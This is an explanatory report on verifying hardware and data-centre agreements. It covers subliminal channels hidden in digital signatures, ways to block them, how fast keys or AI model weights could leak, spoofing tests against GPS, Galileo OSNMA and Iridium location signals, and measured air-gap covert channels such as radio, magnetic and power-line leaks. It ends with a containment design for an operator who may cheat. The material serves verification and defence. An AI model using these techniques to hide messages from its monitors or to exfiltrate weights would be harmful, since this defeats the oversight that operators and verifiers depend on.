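Some details of this story are doubtful. Simmons wrote the history about 20 years after the events and included diagrams from old notes that he no longer understood, and Schmeh could not work out from his account exactly how the attack worked. Schmeh also wrote that SALT II, the arms treaty of 1979, limited the Americans to 100 Minuteman missiles, but one of his readers replied that the treaty required no such reduction and that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the newer MX. The shell game that President Carter did approve had different numbers. The New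 York Review of Books described 200 missiles, each with its own loop of 23 shelters, so five bits would have been enough to find a missile in its loop.

The discovery does not depend on these details. In a much earlier paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), Simmons said that he had first thought of the hidden channel as a way to cheat in systems considered for treaty verification. The paper also gives the method in full.

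### The prisoners' problem

Simmons illustrated the general problem with two prisoners who can communicate only through a warden. The warden reads every message and might forge or alter it, so the prisoners add an authentication code to each one. The warden allows this as long as he can read everything in the messages, so the prisoners hide their escape plan in the code. In the missile plan, the prisoners are the Soviet module and Moscow, and the warden is the United States. In a data centre, the warden is the operator, who watches what the verifier's equipment sends out.

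In Simmons's example, the sender takes 48 bits of information, adds 16 zeros, and encrypts all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts them and accepts the message only if the 16 zeros are there. A forger who sends 64 random bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the zeros. The warden also has the decryption key, so he can confirm that the message contains only what the prisoners agreed to send.

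The prisoners can cheat by secretly choosing a cipher with two encryption keys. The two keys turn the same message into different ciphertexts, but the warden's decryption key recovers the message from either one. The sender uses the first key to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The warden decrypts the ciphertext, finds nothing wrong and passes it on. The receiver encrypts the message with both keys, sees which ciphertext arrived and learns one hidden bit.

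This doubles the number of valid ciphertexts, so a random guess now succeeds once in 32,768 attempts. In general, if a message has r bits of authentication and the prisoners use ℓ of them to hide information, only r − ℓ bits still protect against forgery. Hiding the ten bits that identify a silo would leave six, and a forger would succeed once in 64 attempts. An operator could limit the hidden message by insisting on a short code, but the verifier would want a long one because short codes are easier to forge. Looking for the hidden channel may not help, since Simmons showed that detecting it can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

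### Hiding a message in a random number

Many digital signatures can hide information without becoming easier to forge. A signature scheme that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s shows why. It uses a public prime number p, a public base g and a private key u. To sign a message m, the signer chooses a random number r and calculates two numbers, x and y:

x = gʳ mod p
m = u × x + r × y mod (p − 1)

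Here "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The signer gets x from the first line and then solves the second for y. The signature is the pair x and y. The random r protects the private key, because an outsider has one equation with two unknowns, u and r.

Simmons's trick is to use the hidden message as r. Real schemes use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show the steps. Let p = 23, g = 5 and u = 7, and suppose that the signer wants to sign the message 10 and secretly send the number 9. With r = 9, the signature is x = 11 and y = 17. A receiver who knows the private key puts the known numbers into the second equation:

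10 = 7 × 11 + r × 17 mod 22

The only solution is r = 9. Everyone else sees a valid signature. If the signer encrypts the hidden number first, the encrypted number looks just like an honest signer's random choice.

The receiver needs the private key to do this and can therefore also forge the signer's signature. Simmons tried to remove this weakness in *A Secure Subliminal Channel (?)*. It would not deter a dishonest verifier that had built the equipment and kept a copy of its key, and it should worry the operator, because such a verifier could also forge evidence of a violation. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that designers of sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban required each sensor to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons later proposed linking two or more authentication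 steps so that each party has to trust only the step it supplied.

Keeping the key secret does not close the channel completely. The equipment can try one random value after another until certain bits of x match the hidden message. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues estimate that ten hidden bits take about a thousand tries, and each further bit doubles the work. A slow device could still do this. Simmons describes one version in which the receiver does almost all the calculation, in an abstract that May (1993) posted as *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)*.

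The DSA is a US government standard based on ElGamal's scheme. Simmons called it the best setting for hidden messages yet found. Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues disagreed, because the DSA prevents a further leak that they had discovered in the original scheme. But the signer still chooses a random value. Sandia nevertheless built a DSA-based treaty authentication module, which Draelos describes in *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification*.

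### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a signature scheme with only one valid signature for each message. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends RSA, a widely used scheme that needs no random value. The operator checks the signature with the public key before releasing it, and knows that the equipment could not have produced a different valid one.

This must hold for every signature the receiver would accept, not just those an honest device would produce. Some modern schemes calculate the "random" value from the message and the private key, so an honest device always produces the same signature for the same message. A dishonest device could use any other value, and the operator could not tell without the private key. Some versions of RSA have the same problem because they add random padding.

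The message must also have only one acceptable form. A temperature reading or a precise timestamp gives the equipment somewhere to hide bits, so the operator has to know in advance what an honest message would say. This limits what the verifier can learn. The message can vary somewhat if the operator can remove details before sending it. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, an arms control device that lets the host country review and redact sensor data while the other side can still confirm that the rest is genuine.

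If the signature needs a random value, the equipment and the operator can choose it together. Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, gives a method:

1. The equipment chooses a number and sends the operator a commitment to it, which is like a sealed envelope: the operator cannot see the number, and the equipment cannot change it.
2. The operator chooses a second number at random and sends it to the equipment.
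3. The equipment multiplies the two numbers and uses the result in the signature.
4. The equipment opens its commitment, and the operator checks that the signature really used the product before sending it on.

The operator's number makes the product random, whatever number the equipment chose. The equipment has to commit to its number first, so it cannot choose one that cancels the operator's. One drawback is that every signature requires an exchange of messages. Another is that the sealed equipment has to accept data from the operator, who might use that connection to attack it.

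In Desmedt's other method, which was his main proposal, the warden changes the messages on their way out. He had in mind treaties under which each country would have observation posts in the other, and the host would worry that the posts were spying. The sender proves to the receiver that it knows a secret, without revealing it, by answering a series of random questions. For each question, the sender chooses a number t. The warden chooses a truly random number t′ and multiplies it into what the sender transmits, so the receiver sees only values that depend on t × t′. The answers still pass the receiver's test, but t × t′ is equally likely to be any allowed value, whatever t was. The sender therefore cannot use t to pass a hidden message, however much computing power the receiver has.

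The receiver must send questions into the site each time, whereas an ordinary signature needs only one message out. The receiver could hide instructions in those questions, and blocking this takes another round of commitments. The proof also convinces only the receiver who asked the questions, so a treaty partner could not show it to anyone else later. The sender can also hide some information in a public key by choosing the key specially, but only once.

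The sender can still get one bit through by deliberately giving an invalid answer, which makes the warden stop the exchange. The receiver notices that it stopped. Desmedt did not count this as a subliminal bit because the warden can see it happen and punish the sender. He also pointed out that the method covers only digital content, so small variations in timing or in the shape of the electrical signal need separate treatment.

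### How long it would take to leak a key

A 256-bit encryption key is a useful benchmark for measuring these leaks. At 256 bits a day, the weights of a large AI model, which might fill a terabyte, would take about 86 million years to leak. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key, which would leak in one day.

The most that an output could leak, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different forms it could take. The table assumes one output a day.

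| Daily output | Most it could leak | Time to leak 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail light, at most one "fail" a year | 8.5 bits a year | 30 years |
| Pass/fail light, no limit on "fail" | 1 bit a day | 256 days |
| 8-bit status message at an exact time | 8 bits a day | 32 days |
| The same message, sent at any millisecond within one second | 18 bits a day | 15 days |
| Signature with a free 256-bit value, a million tries, receiver lacks the private key | 20 bits a day | 13 days |
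| The same signature, receiver has the private key | About 256 bits a day | 1 day |

The light is far safer than the signature if it can change only once a day. If it could change every second, it could leak the whole key in 256 seconds. But a plain light is no use to a distant verifier, because the operator could replace it with another. A message with fixed wording, an exact sending time and only one valid signature comes close to combining the light's low leakage with the signature's resistance to forgery. The equipment then controls only whether the message is sent, so it can leak at most one bit a day, like the light.

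An operator should change the key well before the last bit leaks. After 200 days at one bit a day, only 56 bits of a 256-bit key would still be unknown, and a purpose-built machine could search every combination of 56 bits within days as early as 1998. Changing the key does not protect copies of the weights stolen while the old key was in use.

In the fourth row, the message has 256 possible values but can be sent in any of 1,000 milliseconds, so its timing can carry more information than its content. The operator can remove this channel by holding every message in a separate device and releasing it exactly on schedule. Similar timing problems arise when a one-way link returns acknowledgements, and when equipment that inspects nuclear warheads displays a result.

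A dark light is harder to deal with because it adds a third state to green and red. The light could then leak 1.58 bits a day, which shortens the time needed to leak a full key from 256 days to 162. The operator could treat a dark light as a fail, which brings the number of states back to two. Two is the minimum, because a result that never changed would give the verifier no information.

The remaining defence is to limit how often the equipment can fail without explanation. If one failure a year is allowed, it can fall on any of 365 days or not happen, which gives 366 possibilities, or about 8.5 bits. Allowing two failures nearly doubles this to 16 bits a year and cuts the time to leak a key from 30 years to 16. An operator could therefore insist that both sides open and examine the equipment after a second failure, but an unreliable sensor would cause the same interruption in a device that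 leaks nothing.

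## Tests of authenticated satellite signals

Navigation satellites already broadcast the time and their positions worldwide, so a receive-only chip could use these signals without anyone building a new transmitter. The main candidates are the American GPS, the European Galileo, and a time and location service from the satellite company Iridium. They differ in how hard their signals are to forge, and engineers have tested all three.

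### Civilian GPS and a $223 transmitter

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimates that it costs about $200 to spoof GPS, which means sending false signals that a receiver takes for real ones. The figure comes from *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, an August 2018 study by Zeng, Liu and colleagues. They built a portable transmitter for $223 from a $175 software-defined radio (one whose signals a computer generates), a $35 miniature computer, a $10 power bank and a $3 antenna.

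Zeng and colleagues first tested their transmitter on a smartphone in a parked car. The transmitter, in a second car up to 40 metres away, took over the phone's position every time, usually within about a minute. It failed in 20% of attempts at 50 metres and in every attempt at 60 metres. The researchers then asked 40 people to drive in a simulator with falsified navigation, and 38 drove to the wrong destination without noticing.

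The attack works because the format of the civilian GPS signal is public and nothing in the signal proves who sent it. The study tested the attack over the air on somebody else's phone. A chip's owner could plug the same radio into the antenna socket, so the radio's short range would not matter. A position from civilian GPS is therefore very weak evidence of a chip's location if the owner has any motive to cheat.

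### How Galileo authenticates its data

Galileo's free Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) lets a receiver confirm that the data in a satellite's message, such as the satellite's orbit and clock corrections, came from Galileo. The European Union declared the service operational on 24 July 2025.

The designers had very little room to work with. Fernandez-Hernandez, in *Galileo OSNMA*, a presentation from the European Commission, gives the capacity as 40 bits every two seconds. An ordinary 512-bit digital signature would fill the whole channel for 26 seconds. OSNMA instead uses short authentication codes, called tags, and releases the key that produced them later, under a protocol called TESLA. Each satellite sends its message in blocks of 30 seconds:

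1. The first block contains the navigation data.
2. The second contains 40-bit tags for that data, which Galileo computed with a key that it has not yet released.
3. The third contains the key. The receiver uses it to compute the tags again and accepts the data if they match.

A forger without the key can only guess the 40-bit tag, and each guess has about a 1 in 1.1 trillion chance of being right.

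The receiver also has to know that the key is really Galileo's. Galileo makes all its keys in advance, starting from a random number and applying a hash function again and again. A hash function is a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Each key is the hash of the one made before it:

Kₙ = Hash(Kₙ₊₁)

Galileo then releases the keys in reverse order, beginning with K₀, the last one it made. When K₅ arrives, the receiver hashes it once and checks that the result is K₄. Nobody can work out K₆ from K₅, because that would mean reversing the hash. A receiver that has missed an hour of broadcasts hashes the new key 120 times, once for every 30 seconds missed, and the result should match the last key it verified.

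This leaves only the root key, K₀, to authenticate. Galileo signs it with an ordinary digital signature and sends the signature in small pieces over several blocks. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), the receiver checks the signature on the root key, then the newly released key, and finally the tag.

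### What the receiver needs beforehand

The receiver's clock must already be roughly right, because anyone can forge tags with a key that Galileo has released. If the clock is a minute slow, the receiver might accept forged tags as genuine.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* requires the receiver's clock to be accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the mode. In the normal mode, the key follows 30 seconds after the tag. In a slower mode for receivers with poor clocks, it follows after 330 seconds. The slower mode would suit a chip that must go years without a trusted time check, because an ordinary crystal could drift out of tolerance in about six months in the normal mode but would take nearly five years in the slower one.

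The receiver also needs Galileo's public key. It can get replacement keys from the satellites, but it needs the root of a Merkle tree, a number that summarizes a set of public keys, to confirm that a new key belongs to the set. The satellites do not broadcast the root, so the chip's maker would have to install it. The European Union expects to replace the root only after more than ten years and to publish the new one at least two years ahead, so an inspector could bring the new root to an air-gapped site on a routine visit.

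None of this stored material is secret, so an owner would learn nothing useful by reading the chip's memory. The chip does have to protect Galileo's root from changes, because an owner who could write to the memory could replace the root with their own and sign anything.

A chip that halts when authentication fails would also have to tolerate interruptions. The European Union aims for at least four satellites to have fresh tags in 95% of 30-second intervals. A receiver that already has a trusted key needs up to about 130 seconds to get its first authenticated position, and one that must wait for the public key needs up to six hours. In an emergency, Galileo can broadcast an alert for users to stop relying on OSNMA and contact the service centre, but an isolated chip cannot contact the centre.

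OSNMA authenticates the data but not the arrival times. Fernandez-Hernandez warns receiver designers that an attacker can still spoof a position calculated from authentic data.

### Delayed and forged signals that passed the checks

In *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested spoofing attacks on real equipment. They used two software-defined radios, an ordinary computer and a commercial Septentrio receiver that implements OSNMA and gets its initial time from a network server. For one attack, a full forgery, they used an open-source software receiver instead, because the Septentrio could not lock on to their artificial signals.

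| Attack | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Live signals, delayed, sent to a receiver that has just started | Septentrio | Accepted at 29.5 seconds late, rejected at 30.5 |
| Recorded signals, with the receiver's clock set back to match | Septentrio | Accepted at 32 seconds late |
| Live signals, delayed, sent to a receiver already following Galileo | Septentrio | Accepted up to 1.4 seconds late, rejected from 1.5 |
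| False data with tags made from an old key | Software | Accepted, with a false position in the Indian Ocean |

Wang and colleagues reported these limits but not how often each attack succeeded in repeated trials, so their results show that the attacks are possible without showing how reliable they are. The forgery was also less complete than the other attacks, because the software receiver had no working connection to a time server and Wang and colleagues left out the step of falsifying its clock. As a control, they changed the data but not the tags, and the receiver rejected the data.

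The cryptography worked as designed in every case. The forgery used a key that Galileo had already made public, and it succeeded only because the receiver had no information showing that the key was old. The other attacks used real messages. The results agree with the theorem that a receiver cannot determine a signal's delay from a one-way signal alone. They also show that the tolerance is large in practice, since a signal could travel 280,000 km through optical fibre in 1.4 seconds, a distance equal to seven times around the Earth.

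Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the time difference that a receiver will tolerate. They infer from the 30-second limit that the Septentrio uses a looser test than the one OSNMA recommends, and the recommended test would roughly halve the limit. A tighter limit would stop the longer replays but cause more false alarms, since a congested network can give a receiver the wrong time even when its satellite signals are genuine. To stop a 3,000 km relay, the limit would have to fall to about 15 milliseconds.

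The experiments took place while Galileo was still broadcasting OSNMA as a test, before the service was declared operational. But the weakness is in how a receiver handles time. The European Union leaves that to manufacturers and has no plans to certify their receivers.

### Field tests and stated limits

The European Space Agency (ESA) has tested OSNMA receivers at Jammertest, an annual exercise on the Norwegian island of Andøya where the authorities attack satellite navigation. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) reports that the receivers distinguished Galileo's real message from a maliciously modified one, but gives no success rates.

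ESA's result does not contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. It concerns altered data, which OSNMA is designed to detect, and their control test gave the same result. Their successful attacks either left the data unchanged or interfered with the receiver's timekeeping. Jammertest's organisers also use meaconing, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) defines as capturing real satellite signals and rebroadcasting them nearby. A smuggler's relay does the same over a longer distance. ESA's account of the OSNMA trials gives no result for meaconing.

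In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), Galileo's operators at the European GNSS Service Centre write that OSNMA helps receivers identify data that is not authentic, but does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, which means drowning out the signal with noise. The European Union's service definition rules out safety-critical uses unless a certified system supplements OSNMA, and it offers no warranty. It rates the protection as sufficient for consumers and professionals but below what governments need.

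Jamming is a bigger problem for a chip that enforces a rule than for a driver, who can navigate by sight. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports a Finnish finding that strong jamming can overcome and degrade OSNMA. If a chip had to stop whenever it lost the authenticated signal, a hostile neighbour with a jammer could shut down an honest data centre. Letting the chip run for a week without the signal would prevent shutdowns from brief jamming, but it would also let a smuggler use the chip for that week.

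### Authenticating the signal itself

A receiver measures a signal's arrival time by looking for a known pattern, the spreading code, which each satellite repeats continuously. Galileo's open codes are public, so anyone can generate them and choose when they appear to arrive. The next service, the Signal Authentication Service (SAS), encrypts the code on a separate Galileo signal called E6-C. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* outlines a method that avoids giving receivers a secret key:

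1. The service centre takes short pieces of the code that the satellites will transmit later, encrypts each piece with a future OSNMA key, and publishes the results on the internet.
2. The receiver downloads this file. At the scheduled time it records the raw radio signal, which it cannot yet interpret.
3. The satellites release the OSNMA key. The receiver decrypts the piece of code and searches its recording for it. The place where it finds the code gives the arrival time.

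Nobody else could have produced that piece of code before the satellite sent it. Once the key is public, anyone with the file can generate the code, so the receiver's clock must be accurate enough to confirm that it made its recording before the key was released.

Galileo began permanently encrypting the signal on two satellites in December 2025. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that five satellites transmitted the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours on 16 September 2026, and that receivers on Andøya and at an ESA laboratory in the Netherlands used it to find their positions. The Galileo programme plans to encrypt the signal on nearly all its satellites by the end of 2026. *Beyond OSNMA*, a presentation by the EU's space agency, EUSPA, gives early 2027 as the target for an initial service.

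Civilian GPS is further behind. Wang and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that it had no protection comparable even to OSNMA. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) describes the September test as having produced the first civil position from any navigation system with both data and arrival times authenticated, which implies that GPS had not offered this to civilians by then. Galileo's operators plan to have their satellites authenticate GPS data too, some time after 2027, but this would not cover the arrival times of GPS signals.

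An air-gapped site could use SAS because the files only have to travel inwards, through a data diode or on a disk. SAS would also make a relay a little harder. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker decoded satellite messages in one place, sent them over a network at only 15 kilobytes per second, and regenerated the signals at the other end. With an encrypted code, the attacker could not generate the signal in time and would have to forward the raw radio recording, at perhaps ten megabytes per second. A data centre's ordinary connections could easily carry that, and the relayed signal would still arrive only milliseconds late.

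Galileo also has an encrypted service for governments, the Public Regulated Service, which uses certified receivers and has the strongest protection of any Galileo signal. But its receivers must hold secrets, which governments would be reluctant to put inside thousands of chips for export.

### Iridium's stronger signal

Iridium's 66 satellites orbit at about 800 km, much lower than GPS and Galileo satellites, whose signals often fail to penetrate data-centre walls. Since 2016, Iridium's satellites have also broadcast a time and location service, originally called Satellite Time and Location. Satelles ran the service until Iridium bought the company in 2024.

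Satelles' *Current operational Status of LEO-Satellite-Based Time and Location* (2018) describes the signal as 1,000 times stronger than GPS. This is the company's own figure, but it is plausible because the satellites are about 25 times closer, which would make the signal 625 times stronger if the transmitters were otherwise alike. A 2024 paper by a Satelles engineer and a scientist from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the same figure, but they did not measure it for that paper.

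The evidence on indoor reception comes mainly from European Commission tests in late 2021 and early 2022, summarised by Iridium (2026). According to the company, a receiver with a small antenna in the middle of a large building's ground floor never lost the signal, even with the antenna inside a metal filing cabinet. At a demonstration, the service also worked in a bunker with concrete walls a metre thick. Iridium reports a horizontal error of 24 to 27 metres at the 95% level, which is easily accurate enough to identify a data centre. None of the tests Iridium lists took place in a data hall, where metal racks and electrical noise from servers may make reception harder.

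NIST took part in the timing measurements in *The Long-Term Timing Performance of Satellite Time and Location Receivers* (Johnson and Novick, 2024), which compared receivers at its Colorado laboratory with the official US time. A receiver with a rubidium atomic clock stayed within 49 nanoseconds for 100 days, and one with a crystal in a heated enclosure stayed within 178 nanoseconds for 66 days. Both used a rooftop antenna, so these figures do not show how well the service keeps time indoors.

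*Validating the Timing Performance Improvement from Ionospheric Corrections on Iridium PNT Receivers* (Johnson and Novick, 2026) reports that a receiver with a miniature atomic clock kept time to within 40 nanoseconds for 40 days. The spread between its earliest and latest readings was under 80 nanoseconds. Correcting for the delay from the upper atmosphere reduced the spread to nearly 60 nanoseconds according to the paper's abstract, or about 50 according to Iridium's March report. This 10-nanosecond difference is too small to matter for locating chips, since light travels only three metres in that time.

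### Codes that change every second

Satelles also claimed that the service could provide "proof of location". Each satellite covers the ground below it with many overlapping spot beams, and the encrypted bursts in each beam contain codes that change every second and are specific to that area. By this reasoning, a receiver that has the right codes for Singapore at noon must have been there at that time.

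If the chip knows the time, the codes would stop an operator from inventing a location or replaying an old recording. An operator with an antenna in Singapore could still relay each code abroad with most of its one-second lifetime left. To prevent this, Iridium would have to change the codes every few milliseconds, and the chip would need a clock accurate enough to detect the delay.

A receiver that decrypts a private broadcast also needs a secret key, which the operator could try to steal, whereas OSNMA receivers hold only public information. Depending on how the keys work, an operator who extracted one might be able to read the codes on other equipment or produce convincing false bursts. Satelles' presentation gives no details of the keys, and Iridium's summary contains no results from an attack on the codes. The summary does report that the US Department of Transportation gave the service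 its top rating for information security in a 2020 demonstration of 11 technologies.

### When the owner is the attacker

Nearly all these tests assume that the receiver's owner wants the right answer. Zeng and colleagues attacked a driver's receiver from another car, and Wang and colleagues treated the receiver as a victim. The NIST measurements involved no attacker. The owner of a smuggled chip has advantages that none of these attackers had.

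A chip's owner can restart the receiver at any time by switching it off and on, while an outsider has to wait for a restart or jam the receiver. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a receiver that had just started accepted signals 20 times as late as those accepted by a receiver already tracking Galileo. This is a further reason to give the chip a clock that keeps running without power.

The owner could also cheat when installing the receiver. Timing laboratories measure the delays in their antennas and cables and correct for them, as Johnson and Novick did in 2024. If the receiver subtracted whatever cable delay the installer entered, a smuggler could enter 15 milliseconds to cancel the delay from 3,000 km of fibre. The designer would have to limit the correction, for example to one microsecond, which is enough for about 200 metres of cable.

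If Iridium's strong signal reaches the chip indoors, the manufacturer could make relaying harder by sealing the antenna, receiver and chip in one module with no socket for a relay. The owner would then have to block the real signal with metal shielding and rebroadcast the relayed one inside it. The filing cabinet test suggests that ordinary metal furniture would not be enough, but engineers routinely build rooms that keep radio signals out. Such a room would be a minor expense for an owner with millions of dollars' worth of chips. Nobody appears to have tested a sealed module like this against a determined owner.

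The closest example in everyday use is the tachograph, the device in a truck that records how long the driver has been at the wheel. Some drivers and haulage firms have a motive to falsify the record, and they have physical access to the device all day. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a tachograph that supports OSNMA. ESA says only that this makes the signal harder to spoof, and the EU-funded PATROL project added other anti-spoofing techniques to OSNMA in its tachograph receiver. Police can also check a tachograph without relying on satellites, by stopping the truck and comparing its record with the road it is on.

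## Laboratory measurements of leakage across an air gap

Removing a computer's network cable closes its intended data channel, but the machine still draws current and gives off heat, radio waves and magnetic fields, and its fans and casing still vibrate. These effects change with the workload, so a program can send a message by varying the workload. Researchers have measured how fast real computers can send data this way.

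A thief or dishonest verifier who tried to use these channels would usually need malicious software in the operator's machines and a receiver smuggled in nearby. A dishonest operator trying to get the results of forbidden work past the verifier could also hide purpose-built transmitters in the building, which it owns.

### What software alone has achieved

Radio gives the highest rates. *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, describes a program that alters the radio signal from the memory of an ordinary Dell desktop computer. The program sent 300,000 bits per second with under 1% errors when the antenna was near the machine, where the signal was strongest. It still sent 100,000 bits per second with under 0.5% errors when the antenna was in the next office, behind a concrete wall 15 cm thick, and the computer was half a metre from the other side. The signal was usable up to about 3 metres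 from a computer in a metal case, and beyond 8 metres when one panel of the case was glass.

A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, would stop this signal. Slowly changing magnetic fields pass through metal much more easily, and *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) used the field around a computer's processor to send data. The paper is well known for sending 40 bits per second through a Faraday cage, and MIRI gives the distance as 1.5 metres, but these figures come from separate tests. The sensor had to be within about 20 cm to receive 40 bits per second, and at 20 cm at least a fifth of the bits were wrong. At one metre, a server could send 1 bit per second without errors. The cage test used a steady tone from a desktop computer one metre away and sent no message. The greatest distance at which the sensor picked up the server's field was 1.5 metres.

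In 2026, Xiao, Feng and Han used a GPU to get data out of a Faraday cage. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* reports that they first sent about 133 bits per second from three consumer graphics cards to a $3 magnetic sensor 10 cm from the computer, with error rates of 1.2% to 3%. They then put the computer in a cage and the sensor in a nearby drawer, and recovered a 256-byte private key without errors in about 50 seconds, at 41 bits per second. The same program also changed the card's radio emissions, which an antenna could receive 14 metres away when the computer was unshielded. They did not test data-centre chips such as the H100.

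Data can also leak through the electricity supply. *PowerHammer* (2018) reports error-free rates of 1,000 bits per second from a desktop computer and 100 from a server, measured with a sensor clipped around the machine's power cable. At the building's main electrical panel, noise from other appliances limited the desktop to 3 bits per second without errors, or 10 with a 4.2% error rate.

AI training makes a data centre's power use vary in a regular pattern, even without malicious software. About once a second, the chips alternate between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes from a model of a data centre and its meter that a power meter outside the operator's control could detect this pattern, and that hiding it would be expensive. A verifier might welcome this, but it also means that an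 operator who wants to keep the type of work secret is already leaking it through the electricity connection.

The other emissions of ordinary computers are mostly slower. Xiao and colleagues list earlier work in which cooling fan noise carried 0.25 bits per second over a metre. The light on a hard drive reached 4,000 bits per second, according to Zhan and colleagues, but this requires a camera or other sensor with a line of sight to the light. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) gives a rate of 1 to 8 bits an hour for heat passing between neighbouring computers. Its own method uses a computer's control over its USB devices to send 0.2 to 1 bit per second. Sending a 256-bit key this way would take 4 to 21 minutes, during which somebody might notice a phone or mouse repeatedly switching on and off.

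Leaks inside a single server matter too, although they do not cross an air gap. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that two cooperating programs on different GPUs in one server passed data at 20 to 50 bits per second, with an error rate of at most 2%. If checking equipment shared a server with the operator's work, a program with no outbound connection could pass a key to one that was allowed to send messages.

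Signals can also get in. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) showed that malicious code can make some circuit boards receive radio signals even though they contain no radio. An attacker could use this to send new instructions to software already inside.

### What hidden transmitters add

Purpose-built hardware can be thousands of times faster. The figures for sound and coolant come from experiments that MIRI collected in its 2026 survey. Ultrasonic transmitters have sent 800,000 bits per second through 0.7 metres of air and 180,000 through 6 metres. Solid metal carries sound even better, and one team sent 17 million bits per second through a steel block 63.5 mm thick. The team used gel to join the transmitter to clean, flat metal, which would be harder to do unnoticed on a server rack.

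Liquid cooling connects the racks with water-filled pipes, which can carry both sound and electrical signals. One experiment used sound to send 4 million bits per second through two layers of steel with water between them. A leak from a rack would instead have to travel along the pipe, and MIRI found few strong studies of that. For electrical signals in coolant, MIRI has only a calculation, which gives hundreds of thousands of bits per second through two metres of water. There is direct evidence for power cables, since household adapters already send millions of bits per second over mains wiring.

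Optical fibre has by far the greatest capacity. *Experimental Demonstration of Encryption and Steganography in Optical Fiber Communications* (2017) reports a hidden signal of 16 billion bits per second in a fibre that was also carrying a public signal. The hidden signal was about 30 times weaker than the noise. In *PHY Covert Channels* (2014), Lee, Wang and Weatherspoon hid messages in tiny changes to the gaps between ordinary network packets. In tests on a US research network, they sent more than 80,000 bits per second over thousands of miles, with an error rate below 10%.

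These methods need a fibre that leaves the site, so a complete air gap would prevent them. But a data centre that serves customers needs some fibres, and an operator could easily hide another one less than a millimetre thick.

### From the office to the data hall

The software experiments all depend on malicious code already running on the isolated computer. That condition is hard for an outside thief to meet, but a dishonest operator can run any program it likes.

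The surroundings also make a large difference. Zhan and colleagues repeated an earlier radio attack, GSMem, at its original speed of 1,000 bits per second. GSMem's inventors had reported errors in 0.087% of bits. Zhan and colleagues found errors in 4.7% on one computer, using a cheaper radio in a normal office, and in 38% through the wall. Random guessing would get 50% wrong. Yu, Fu and colleagues criticise most work on memory radiation for assuming an ideal radio environment and equipment that never moves.

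None of the software attacks took place in a data hall, where thousands of similar machines would add their own noise. That noise could greatly reduce the data rate, as the drop from 1,000 to 3 bits per second at PowerHammer's electrical panel suggests. But the magnetic field in Guri and colleagues' tests grew stronger as more of the server's processor cores were used, so a program that controlled a whole rack of GPUs might produce a much stronger signal than a single desktop card does. Only a test in a real data hall would show which effect is larger.

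The thief also has to get a receiver close to the machine. The receiver in *SmartAttack* (2025) is a smartwatch, which an employee might wear to work without knowing that it was compromised. Verification could make this easier by bringing inspectors and their equipment near the racks. A cheating operator, by contrast, can put a receiver in the next room and connect it to the internet.

### A defence against an operator who must not be caught

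MIRI's survey includes a design for limiting these leaks in a data centre whose owner may be cheating. The design assumes a "covert adversary", an operator who accepts monitoring and exploits gaps only where the risk of discovery is low. Ordinary computer security has to stop every attack, but here the operator loses if the verifier discovers a single attempt, so each extra sensor or inspection makes cheating less attractive. The risk of discovery would not deter a state ready to abandon the agreement, or a thief who would be far away by the time anybody noticed.

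The design also allows a few thousand bits per second to escape, a rate MIRI considers useless for training one model across separate groups of machines and nearly useless for running one that way. Allowing this leakage makes the defences much cheaper and lets MIRI ignore magnetic fields and heat, which carry data too slowly to exceed the limit.

MIRI's example design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight NVIDIA racks. One millimetre of steel is far more than enough to absorb the radio signal from a computer's memory, so the weak points are the openings for air, water and cables. The design runs the air, water and cables through passages with at least two right-angled bends.

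Inside the enclosure, a jammer would fill the radio bands with noise that the operator could not predict. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, limiting a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second requires noise about 1.4 million times stronger than any signal reaching a receiver. An antenna behind the jammer would monitor for unauthorized signals. The jammer could pause briefly so the antenna could detect them, or the antenna's electronics could subtract the noise, since the verifier knows exactly what the jammer is sending. Ordinary radios have used subtraction to reduce their own jamming about 8,000-fold. The operator would then need a signal strong enough for its receiver to pick up through the jamming but too weak for the verifier's antenna to detect.

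Power cables are harder to protect because a filter has to let the electricity through. Commercial filters built to US government standards against stray emissions usually leave a gap at low frequencies. According to MIRI, a gap of 10 kilohertz could carry 10,000 to 67,000 bits per second on each cable, or up to 4.3 million on the 64 cables of an eight-rack group. MIRI would jam and monitor the cables as well, and expects this to leave only tens of bits per second on each. At 50 bits per second each, the 64 cables would together carry 3,200, most of a 5,000-bit allowance.

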